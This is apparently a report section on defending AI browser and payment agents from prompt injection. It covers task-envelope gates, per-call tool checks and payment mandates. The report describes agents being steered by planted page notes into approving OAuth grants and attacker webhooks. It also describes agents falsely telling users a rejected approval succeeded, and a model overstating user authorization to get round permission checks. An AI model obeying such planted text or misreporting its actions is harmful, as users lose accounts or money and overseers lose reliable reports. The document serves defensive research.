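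Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 imitation websites with labels on every element, to compare the defenses. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need data to cross origins, and 56 attacks, 26 of which stay within one origin. Half the attacks are meant to cause an unauthorized action and half to leak data.

In 50 of the attacks, the researchers replaced the main model's response with the actions the attacker wanted as soon as a hostile instruction reached it, so these attacks measure what the defense stops if the model doesn't resist. In the other six, the hostile text contained false data instead of instructions, and the model generated its own response.

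SPIDES stopped every attack with all five models. The table gives the other results, combining the paper's figures for each kind of attack and task.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 57.9% | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 58.2% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.1% |
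| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 53.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 65.7% | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 73.2% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% |

SOPGuard's failures here are consistent with its zero on SOPBench, which tests only leaks between origins, the one thing SOPGuard checks for. MicroNet includes leaks within an origin and unauthorized actions that move no data.

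With SPIDES, task completion fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for the two GPT models and Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES because safety filters had been refusing tasks whose attachments contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model.

The six attacks with false data matter more than their number suggests. The researchers also tested UCM, an earlier design that hides text written by a site's users and lets a second model answer questions about it only in restricted forms, such as a number or a choice from a list. UCM stopped all 50 attacks that used instructions, but the false data still got through in 43 to 63% of runs, depending on the model, because the main model acted on the restricted answers. A hostile review that gives a false price works the same way. SPIDES blocks such attacks by keeping the answer marked as coming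 from an untrusted source after the agent has seen it.

This security raises model fees and interrupts the user. An average task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 in model fees, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 with no defense. SPIDES generated 1.84 approval requests per completed task, and SOPGuard generated 0.22. The researchers assumed an ideal user who approves every legitimate request and denies every one that an attacker has influenced. A real user who approved the wrong account number would let the attack succeed, and MicroNet can't measure how often that would happen.

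SPIDES also needs websites to label their content. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide, and expect the burden to be small for most operators. But plenty of sites provide that information badly or not at all. SPIDES treats unmarked text on a trusted site as trusted, so if a trusted shop forgot to mark its reviews, they would be treated as trusted. An XSS flaw would let an attacker change the labels.

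SPIDES doesn't replace the older CSRF defenses either. Its threat model excludes CSRF and assumes that websites already have working protections such as tokens.

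## Browser agents at consent screens: checking the request against the task

Chrome's origin sets, SOPGuard and SPIDES use information about websites to limit what an agent does next. A service can also compare the agent's request, when it arrives, with what the user asked for. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested such a check on two actions that give an outsider lasting access to an account.

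One of these actions is approving a consent screen, the page where an OAuth service asks whether a program, called the *client*, may use the user's account. The *scope* states what the client may do there. Attackers already exploit these screens through *consent phishing*, in which they register their own client and lure a signed-in person into approving it on the service's genuine page. An agent in the user's session can also give that approval, in which case the attacker doesn't have to fool a person.

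### An access grant and a webhook

In the access-grant scenario, a support engineer asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. Somebody has added a two-sentence note to the page that is worded like ordinary workflow text and presents an access approval as part of the work. The note links to a consent screen where a client named Billing Export Helper requests access to an account named Billing Workspace. The engineer asked only for a summary, so any approval goes beyond the task.

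The other scenario involves a *webhook*, which a service uses to send notices of account events to a chosen web address. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide, and a note in the guide gives an address on an outside server. The user delegated setup work but never chose where the account's billing events should go.

Hossen ran both scenarios on a local server that gave each party its own host name, so the page with the note and the page with the button had separate origins. The server had no login and treated every request as part of the user's session. It recorded approvals and registrations but issued no access tokens and sent no events. The experiment therefore measures only whether outsiders would have gained access.

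The agents ran on Browser Use, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues had also attacked, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 as the model. They received each page as text, without screenshots, and could take up to 12 steps. The pages contained no labels such as "attacker" or "untrusted" that might have warned the model.

### Results of the 370 runs

Hossen compared the attacks with three controls:

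- In the *benign* control, the task is the same but the page contains no harmful note. An approval here would mean that the agent grants access without any prompting.
- In the *authorized* control, the user's task itself asks for the action and names the client and account, or the webhook address. A defense that blocks this action has raised a false alarm.
- In the *near-miss* control, which Hossen ran only for the access grant, the user asks the agent to approve the right client for an account named Billing Workspace Archive. The page asks for access to Billing Workspace instead.

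The table gives the number of runs in which the approval or registration went through. The last two columns show two defenses, a written policy in the agent's prompt and a gate at the service.

| Condition | No defense | Policy in the prompt | Gate at the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 73 of 73 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
| Benign control | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 73 |
| Authorized control | 19 of 19 | 9 of 10 | 73 of 73 |
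| Near-miss control | Not run | Not run | 0 of 13 |

Without a defense, every attack succeeded with both models in both scenarios. Of the 73 successes, 53 were access grants and 20 were webhooks. The consent screen gave little protection even though it showed the agent what it was approving. The displayed scope contained the word "privileged" in all 53 grants, and ten of the grants came from a version of the screen that asked the reader to review the details before approving.

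The benign runs indicate that the note caused the approvals. This evidence is a little weak in the access-grant scenario, because removing the note also removed the link to the consent screen. In the webhook scenario, the guide kept its link to the settings page, and the agent sent no registration in any of the 20 benign runs.

Attacks of this kind can fail, despite the 100% success rate on these pages. Each scenario in the main evaluation used a single note that was direct and easy to see. On an earlier version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs and Haiku 4.5 in all 10. When Hossen used a less direct note in small print, Haiku approved the access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The note's wording and placement, both of which the attacker chooses, therefore greatly affect how often the attack succeeds.

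### The policy in the prompt

Under the written policy, only the user's task could authorize an approval, and Haiku 4.5 was to treat page text as untrusted. It was to refuse any unrelated approval requested on a page and still finish the summary. Haiku approved the access anyway in 7 of 10 attack runs. The policy probably helped somewhat, since Haiku had approved access in all 45 undefended access-grant attacks, but one of the ten authorized runs failed to complete.

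The same policy did much better on the earlier version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages named the parties' roles in their addresses, marked the note as untrusted in the HTML, and used the words "OAuth consent", which matched the policy's wording. The two versions differ in too many ways to tell which cue helped, but a developer who had tested only the earlier pages would have greatly overestimated how well the policy works. Hossen recommends testing defenses on pages without such labels, and counting the requests an agent sends as well as the actions that complete.

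### The gate as set membership

Hossen's gate enforces the same policy in the service's own code. Before the agent starts, the service receives the *task envelope*, the set of actions and parameters that the user's task authorizes. For access grants, each member of this set is a tuple, an ordered list of the form

(client, account, scope)

When an approval arrives, the service computes the tuple *t* for that request and compares it with the envelope *E*. It accepts the request only if

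*t* ∈ *E*

In the access-grant scenario, the page always leads the agent to the same request, *t* = (Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace, *s*), where *s* is the scope of the pending request. Whether the service accepts it depends on the task:

| User's task | Envelope *E* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the page | Empty | Rejected |
| Approve the client for Billing Workspace | {(Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace, *s*)} | Accepted |
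| Approve the client for Billing Workspace Archive | {(Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace Archive, *s*)} | Rejected |

For a webhook, the only parameter is the address, and the service checks that it matches the one in the task character for character.

The gate doesn't make the agent harder to steer. The agent sent the request in all 70 gated attack runs and often tried again after a rejection. It sent 103 requests in total, and the service rejected them all. This result follows largely from the design, because the attack tasks had empty envelopes and the testbed offered no other way to complete the action. The runs add evidence that the agents reached the gate each time and that the gate didn't interfere with any of the 73 authorized runs.

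The near-miss control is a harder test, since a gate that rejected everything would also have stopped the attacks. Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and the gate rejected it each time. An envelope that named only the client would have let these requests through. GPT-5.5 never submitted it in 8 runs, and explained in its answers that the account on the screen differed from the one in the task. Yet it had approved access in all 8 undefended attacks on the summary task. It apparently noticed when the page conflicted with the task, but didn't treat the absence of any authorization as a reason to stop.

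### Why a form token can't replace the envelope

The consent screen could include a CSRF token, which the agent would submit with the approval. Like the HMAC token in the bank's transfer form, the token wouldn't be tied to the details of the request.

Adding the client, account and scope to the HMAC wouldn't stop this attack, in which the agent opens the genuine consent screen for the wrong account and submits it unchanged. The token would be valid for that account, because it only shows that nobody altered the form after the service produced it. A webhook token can't include the address, because the service issues the token before anyone types the address. In both cases, the service has no record of what the user asked for and can't get one from its own page.

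Hossen calls CSRF the best-known confused deputy on the web but considers *clickjacking* the closer comparison. In clickjacking, an attacker's page displays a service's real page in a disguised frame, so the user presses the real button without knowing it. Like the agent's request, the resulting request comes from the genuine page and contains the genuine token, whereas an ordinary forged request comes from the attacker's page.

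A site prevents clickjacking by forbidding other sites to load its pages in a frame. This doesn't help against a steered agent, because the agent opens the consent screen as a normal page.

### What the experiment supplied to the gate

The gate received a correct envelope in every run. In some runs Hossen wrote it by hand, and in the others a small program extracted it from the task. The program recognized only the two sentence forms used in the authorized controls and returned an empty envelope for anything else. Users phrase requests in many different ways, so a real service would need a more flexible extractor. If that extractor made a mistake, the gate would reject an action the user wanted or accept one the user didn't want.

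Hossen's server checked that the submitted scope matched the one in the pending request, but didn't compare it with the task. A real client chooses which scope to request, so a user who asks the agent to approve Billing Export Helper might give that client far more access than expected, and the gate would accept the request. Hossen says that a deployed envelope must also name the scope. That makes the check stronger, but many users wouldn't know which scope to state.

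The service must also detect when an agent is acting. The test server had this information from the start. Unless agents identify themselves to websites, as Shapira and colleagues proposed, the service must either require an envelope from everyone or let unidentified agents through without one. It must also receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't write to. Some proposals, such as signed mandates for payments, would send a user's limits along with an agent's requests. A company that runs agents on its own internal applications could start sooner because it controls both the agents and the applications.

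Some checks could run outside the service. A webhook request contains the address, so the browser or a proxy could compare that address with the envelope before sending the request. For a consent screen, the client and account may appear only in the service's record of the pending request, in which case the service has to make the comparison. Wherever the gate runs, it protects only the actions that pass through it. If another page on the service has the same effect but no gate, an attacker can try to steer the agent there.

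Vague tasks cause a different problem. "Complete any pending setup tasks" names no webhook address, so its envelope is empty and the gate rejects legitimate addresses as well as hostile ones. The user then has to repeat the request with the address included. Every guide in Hossen's tests that listed an address listed the attacker's, so the results don't measure how often honest users would have to do this. The payment to Dana has the same problem, because a strict gate at the bank would reject any account number unless the user supplied it or the bank already had Dana as a saved payee.

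### The rejected request in the agent's summary

An agent can still pass an attacker's request to the user after the gate has stopped it. In 49 of the 53 gated attacks on the consent screen, the agent listed approving the access as a next step in its final summary. In two others, it stated that the access had been approved, though the service had rejected it. The agent did not mention in any of the summaries that the request was outside the task.

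A user who follows such advice approves the request on the consent screen, and the attacker gets access because a gate on agents' requests doesn't apply to a person's own click. This is consent phishing, except that the lure comes from the user's own assistant, which the user has more reason to trust than a stranger's email.

The service's wording may explain part of the difference. Its rejection page for webhooks said that the address could not be added, and every summary correctly reported that the registration had failed. The page for access grants said only that the review could not be completed. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that deployments treat the agent's summary as text that may have come from a page. The direct report would correct the two false claims of approval, but to warn the other 49 users, it would also have to explain that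 the request was outside their task.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Agents that work through tools instead of web pages need the same check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The June 2026 audit looked at what happens after a model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs.

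All three packages let developers choose which tools to expose to the model, but by default none of them checked whether the values in a particular call were authorized. Exposing a refund tool lets the agent issue refunds, but doesn't specify which customer should get one or for how much. The packages may check that the arguments have the right format, which catches a missing account number but not a well-formed number belonging to an attacker.

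Developers can add stronger checks. LangChain, for example, can require a person to approve a call, but this is off by default. Stripe's toolkit can limit the agent to certain actions, and Stripe's restricted keys limit what the toolkit can do, but neither sets a rule for an individual payment. Mellafe Zuvic audited only the public code, so Stripe's remote servers may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't allege a security vulnerability in any of the packages, because they leave this decision to the developer by design.

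To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a simulated merchant's payout account to an unauthorized one, and LangChain ran it. ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, rejected the same call because the new account wasn't on the operator's list of approved accounts.

ScopeGate rejects a call unless it passes every check that applies to it. The operator must have listed the tool and any restricted values, and a payment must be within a set limit. Some actions also need a key that guards against accidental repeats. If ScopeGate encounters an error, it rejects the call.

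Such a gate can easily fail. An early version rejected a payment if its amount was greater than the limit. But a payment passed if its amount was "not a number", a special software value for which every such comparison is false. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is an ordinary number between zero and the limit.

In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the repaired program stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that learned from its rejections. It also allowed ten legitimate calls. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small and Mellafe Zuvic wrote the program.

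ScopeGate's policy comes from the operator and doesn't depend on what the user asked for, so it would allow a refund to the wrong customer if that customer was on the list and the amount was below the limit. Hossen's task envelope is narrower, but checking only whether a request is in the envelope doesn't limit how many times it can be made. If an envelope contained a payment of 40 dollars to Dana, the gate would accept that payment twice unless something else detected the repeat.

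*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and also concluded that systems should authorize each action separately. The two main unsolved problems it identifies are enforcement while the agent is running and limiting the combined effect of a series of individually permitted actions.

### The objection that strict rules block legitimate requests

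Hossen's gate rejects anything the task doesn't name. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that rules this strict will also block actions the user would have wanted. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. A defense that keeps the agent from relying on anything in the email would protect against an invented approval, but would also make the agent ignore a real one, which it should take into account.

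Their argument draws on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can answer one of them falsely, for example by inventing an approval that would make the action appropriate if it were real.

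They also give a short proof. Suppose an action is legitimate in one situation and part of an attack in another, and the agent has exactly the same information in both. It must then act with the same probability *q* in both. It carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates always add up to 1:

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

No policy can reduce one without increasing the other. To do better, the agent needs more information, which it could get by asking the user or checking a signature, for example. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the proof doesn't show that indistinguishable situations always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify.

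Hossen's webhook scenario can produce such a pair. A guide with a legitimate address may look the same as one with an attacker's address, and the user's task includes neither address. The gate in effect sets *q* to zero, so it blocks every attack but also every legitimate registration until the user supplies the address.

In the near-miss control, by contrast, the user named the account, so the task gave Haiku 4.5 enough information to decide correctly, and it still got the decision wrong. In cases like this, the gate prevents the error without blocking anything legitimate. How much the objection matters in practice therefore depends on how much users leave unstated.

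Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect users to leave much unstated, and their experiments show that models handle vague permission poorly. In 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from another person without saying what was excluded. That person then asked for something the permission didn't cover. Three models carried out the request in 30 to 36% of cases. When the agent had already handled some permitted requests from the same person, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

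In another experiment, an email requested one authorized action and an unauthorized message to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorized message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the others' to zero, even though no gate enforced the limit.

For looser instructions, an envelope could list a category, such as any webhook address on the company's own domain, instead of one exact address. This would block fewer legitimate requests but give an attacker more options. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what the user wanted. They define the checks a secure agent would need but caution that perfect versions may not exist in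 practice.

### Would better models make the gate unnecessary?

Models have become much harder to steer with known attacks. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose system card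 has its own section on injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Other companies publish less. VentureBeat found in June that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included only one prompt injection score, which covered connections to other applications, not browsing. At the time, Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

A low average attack success rate on a benchmark doesn't rule out a single attack text that works nearly every time. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Haiku 4.5 in the browser succeeded 12.0% of the time, or 2.4% with the product's improved safeguards. In Hossen's undefended runs, which lacked those safeguards, the same model carried out all 55 attacks. The results are compatible because Anthropic tested many attack techniques, while Hossen repeated one note per scenario.

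Attackers also adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write emails to steer an assistant running Sonnet 4.6, then revise the emails after each failure. Fixed emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases, but the revised ones succeeded in 96.7%. The revised emails also worked on other models without further changes, in 63% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 93% with Gemini 3 Pro. Many of them contained forged messages in which the user appeared to give permission. Hossen's gate would not have accepted such permission, because it takes the envelope only from the task.

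Forged permission may remain a problem in newer models. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and involved no attacker, only the model trying to finish the user's task. A gate at the service could stop these actions too, if they had to pass through it.

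Many agents won't run on the best model. Across 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized action in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for the leading ones. Some of the leading models also did badly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such attempts.

Better models will less often send requests that the gate has to reject. But even a rare mistake can be serious when an action grants lasting access, and checking a tuple against a set takes very little computation once the service has the envelope. Without such a gate, the user depends much more on the model's resistance to attack. And when a task doesn't include a webhook address, even a perfect model may be unable to tell a legitimate address from a hostile one. It can ask the user which address to register, and the answer would supply the address missing from the envelope.

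## Payment approvals tied to an amount and a payee

A task envelope records the user's request before the agent starts work. A bank can also ask the customer to approve a payment just before the money moves, when the payee and amount are already set, and make the approval valid only for that payee and amount. European payment law requires such approvals for many online payments, and Google has published a protocol that applies the same idea to purchases by AI agents. Some ordinary websites use a weaker version, in which a CSRF token is valid for only one kind of action.

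### Tokens for one form or one named action

A basic CSRF token works with every form in a session, so an attacker who obtains it from a newsletter form can use it to forge a transfer. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, can issue a different token for each form. It computes the token from the form's address and method, so the token for a bank's transfer form would be

*token* = HMAC(*k*, "/transfer#post")

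where *k* is a secret from the customer's session. The newsletter token would then fail on the transfer form. But the hash doesn't cover the payee or the amount, and Rails leaves out any values that follow the path in the form's address. Developers turn these tokens on with a setting, which the Rails source code on gem.sh lists beside one that checks the Origin header.

The publishing software WordPress ties its tokens to a named action, such as deleting a comment. Mann explains in *WordPress Nonces* that each token is a hash of the user's ID, the action's name, the session and the current 12-hour period. WordPress calls these tokens nonces, which normally means numbers used only once, but a user can submit the same one repeatedly. *Understand and use WordPress nonces properly* (WordPress Developer Blog, 2023) says they last between 12 and 24 hours by default. WordPress's official documentation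 warns that they don't prevent replay and that developers should never rely on them for authorization.

Developers can make the action's name more specific. A tutorial from the web host Hostinger adds the comment's number to it, so a token for deleting comment 17 fails on comment 18. This works because the site, when it produces the page, already knows which comment a button will delete. A transfer form, like the webhook form, is still blank at that point, so its token can't cover the payee or the amount. The more specific name also doesn't stop a steered agent from deleting comment 18, because the agent can open the page for that comment and find a valid token there.

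### Dynamic linking in European payment law

A stronger rule, called *dynamic linking*, appears in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It applies when a customer authenticates to make an online payment, which requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password, something the customer has, such as a phone, and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. The authentication produces a code, and the bank must ensure that:

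- the payer knows the amount and the payee
- the code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to
- the code the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee
- any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once, so an attacker can't replay it as they could a WordPress nonce. Neither of the two amendments listed in the official text as consolidated on September 12, 2023 changed Article 5.

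The law doesn't require a particular technology. The European Commission (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures in the regulation's recitals as possible bases for the code. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't need to compute the code.

The binding is looser when a customer approves a batch of payments at once. The code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees, but the article doesn't mention each payee's share. If a batch pays Dana 40 dollars and a landlord 1,000, somebody could swap the two amounts after the approval without changing the total or the payees, and a code that covered only what the article requires would still be valid.

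Banks may also skip authentication for some payments, and then no code ties the payment to an approval. The exemptions cover payments to anyone on a trusted list the customer has created, and later payments in a series with the same payee and amount. Payments of up to 30 euros can also be exempt, as long as earlier ones since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. Under these exemptions, a steered agent could send a trusted payee the wrong amount or send a stranger several small payments. Adding a payee to the trusted list requires authentication, and the customer should check that approval at least as carefully as one for a single payment.

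### A keyed code for the transfer to Dana

The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but a keyed code similar to the HMAC token can provide the binding:

*c* = HMAC(*k*, *s*, *p*, *a*, *e*, *n*)

Here *k* is a secret key that the bank shares with an app on the customer's phone, *s* is the session, *p* the payee's account number, *a* the amount, *e* an expiry time and *n* a number the bank uses only once. The payment to Dana could then work as follows:

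1. The agent enters the account number and the amount on the bank's website. The bank sends these values to the phone with *s*, *e* and *n*, but doesn't move any money yet.
2. The app shows the payee and the amount. If the customer approves with a fingerprint, the app computes *c* and returns it to the bank.
3. The agent submits the final transfer request.
4. The bank computes the code again from the values in that request. It pays only if the two codes match, the time *e* has not passed and nobody has used *n* before.

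The table shows what happens if something changes along the way.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The customer approves 40 dollars to Dana's account, and nothing changes | Paid |
| The amount becomes 4,000 dollars after the approval | Rejected, because *a* differs |
| The account number changes after the approval | Rejected, because *p* differs |
| The agent submits the approved transfer again | Rejected, because *n* has been used |
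| The agent submits the transfer too late | Rejected, because *e* has passed |
| The agent enters a planted account number before the approval | Paid, unless the customer notices |

An ordinary CSRF check would let all of these requests through. The keyed code stops four of them and also prevents the repeated payment that a simple task envelope would allow.

In the last case, the code is correctly computed for the attacker's account. The customer would probably notice an amount of 4,000 dollars, but has no easy way to recognize a wrong account number. If the app shows the name that the agent typed, the customer will see "Dana" whichever account gets the money. The app would protect the customer better if it showed the account holder's name from bank records and indicated that the customer had never paid this account before. An attacker could still open an account in a similar name, but would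 have to prepare it for a particular victim.

An HMAC works between a customer and a bank, but it is less suitable for a purchase that involves several companies, because anyone who can check the code has the key and could have produced the code. With a digital signature, only the customer's device needs the private key, and a shop or card network can check the signature without being able to forge one.

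### Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore requires developers to treat every model and agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent.

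AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two *mandates*, signed records of what an agent may buy and pay. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items. The Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for those items, and includes the payee, the amount and the payment method.

When the user is present, the process resembles the keyed code:

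1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a *Trusted Surface*, a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model.
3. The Trusted Surface shows the purchase to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. It then signs the mandates with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
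5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks them against the cart before taking the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart. If anyone changes an item or the price after approval, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse the order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows the company that provides the agent to sign, instead of the user signing with their own key. The merchant then has to trust that company's assurance that a person approved the purchase.

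### Spending limits when no person is present

A user may want the agent to buy something later, such as a pair of shoes once their price drops below 100 dollars. There is no cart yet, so the user can't approve an exact purchase. Instead, the Trusted Surface signs *open* mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the user's limits.

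With the user present, the approval fixes one payee *p*₀ and one amount *a*₀, and the payment must satisfy

*p* = *p*₀ and *a* = *a*₀

An open mandate can replace this with a set of permitted payees *P* and a maximum amount *M*:

*p* ∈ *P* and *a* ≤ *M*

AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines limits on the date, the number of payments and their total. These limits can be narrow. In an example from the documentation, the agent may buy one particular pair of shoes from one merchant for up to 200 dollars within an hour, and it buys them for 199.

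Wider limits let an attacker influence more of the purchase. Suppose the user who wants headphones approves any purchase of up to 100 dollars from Alder or Birch. The false review about Birch's fee could then lead the agent to buy from Alder at a higher price without breaking the mandate. AP2's security guidance says that an injection can lead the agent to make a poor purchase, and relies on the limits to cap the loss.

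That bound also depends on nobody using the same open mandate twice. The specification prohibits the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though the designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but the security guidance doesn't require them to. If none of them checked, an agent could spend the full limit at each of several shops. The budget limit for recurring payments is stronger, because whoever checks it must add up what the agent has already spent.

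The agent also drafts the open mandates, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent turns a request into limits. A steered agent could propose a higher maximum or an extra merchant. As with the planted account number, the signature then protects the wrong terms unless the user notices them on the Trusted Surface. A merchant that is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to return and approve the exact cart.

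### Version and adoption

AP2's documentation still gave the version as 0.2 in August 2026. Google announced that version in April, adding support for payments with no person present (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) describes both as a foundation that the Alliance's payments group will evaluate and develop further. The final standard may therefore differ from AP2.

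Many companies have expressed interest in the protocol, but there is little evidence of real use. In *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (October 2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb wrote that over 60 organizations were working with it. In July 2026, the software company Lumar classed the protocol's adoption as early pilots and found no verified production deployment by a third party. The protocol's first version focused on card payments, and bank transfers such as the one to Dana were planned for later.

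The card industry is working on the same problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, was developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer had authorized an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

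### The red-team test of a shopping agent

A mandate protects a purchase only after the agent has chosen it. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether an attacker could influence that choice. They built a shopping system that followed AP2's process for a user who is present, using an earlier version of the mandates. Its four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled shopping, the merchant's catalog, payment processing and the user's stored credentials. In every trial the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use.

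In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid instructions in a product description. The agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials with the attack and in none of the 10 without it. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In the other four, the product partly fit the request, so it was harder to tell how much the instructions had contributed.

The researchers measured the ranking, not completed purchases. In this process, the user must still approve the cart and might reject shoes of the wrong brand. But the cart shows only the product the agent picked, so a user who sees plausible shoes at an acceptable price has no reason to suspect that a better pair was further down the list.

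In the second attack, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data from the credentials agent. The attack exposed data from another account in 2 of 10 trials, and the system partly attempted to access such data in 3 more. In one case, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking it again.

These two failures need different repairs. Version 0.2 requires ordinary code to perform each role's verification, even if a model handles the communication. A credential provider that followed this rule wouldn't let a model decide whose data to release. The ranking attack would still be possible, because AP2 doesn't govern how the agent searches for products. The study shows that a mandate can be valid even when the choice behind it was manipulated. It can't show how often current agents would fail, because it used only 10 trials per condition, one shopping request and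 a model that is now old.

### A screen and a key the agent can't operate

An approval is weak evidence that the customer agreed to a payment if the agent can give the approval itself, as Hossen's agents did on consent screens, or can read the required code, as Comet's agent did in the user's mailbox. The customer needs to see the payment on a separate screen and approve it with a key that works only when the customer acts.

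The European regulation partly provides for this. If a customer authenticates on a device with many uses, such as a phone, the bank must use separate secure environments and check that nobody has altered the software. These measures address a compromised device, but an agent that the user has allowed to operate the phone could perhaps tap "approve" without altering the software. A fingerprint reader or a physical button is safer, provided the agent can't trigger it through software or use a stored passcode instead.

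AP2 keeps language models out of the Trusted Surface, the screen where the user approves a payment, but the company that makes the shopping agent may provide that screen within the same app. The separation then holds only if the app prevents the agent from clicking on the screen, changing what it displays or using the signing key.

### Exact values instead of the agent's summary

The approval screen should take the amount and payee from the data that the code or signature will cover, because a description written by the agent may contain the attacker's claims. In most of Hossen's attacks on the consent screen with the gate in place, the agent's final summary recommended the approval that the gate had rejected.

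This matters for AP2's open mandates too. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants it to buy, which can reveal an honest misunderstanding. But a steered agent could describe a $100 limit while proposing a mandate with a $1,000 limit. The user can detect this only on the Trusted Surface, which displays the mandate's contents.

Exact values are sometimes hard to understand. Few people can tell whose account a number belongs to, and someone approving monthly payments may not work out their yearly total. Ordinary code can show the registered account holder or the most the agent could spend under the mandate, without involving the agent. For example, if a mandate allows 12 payments of up to 100 dollars each, the screen should show that the total could reach 1,200 dollars.

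### Few enough requests to read

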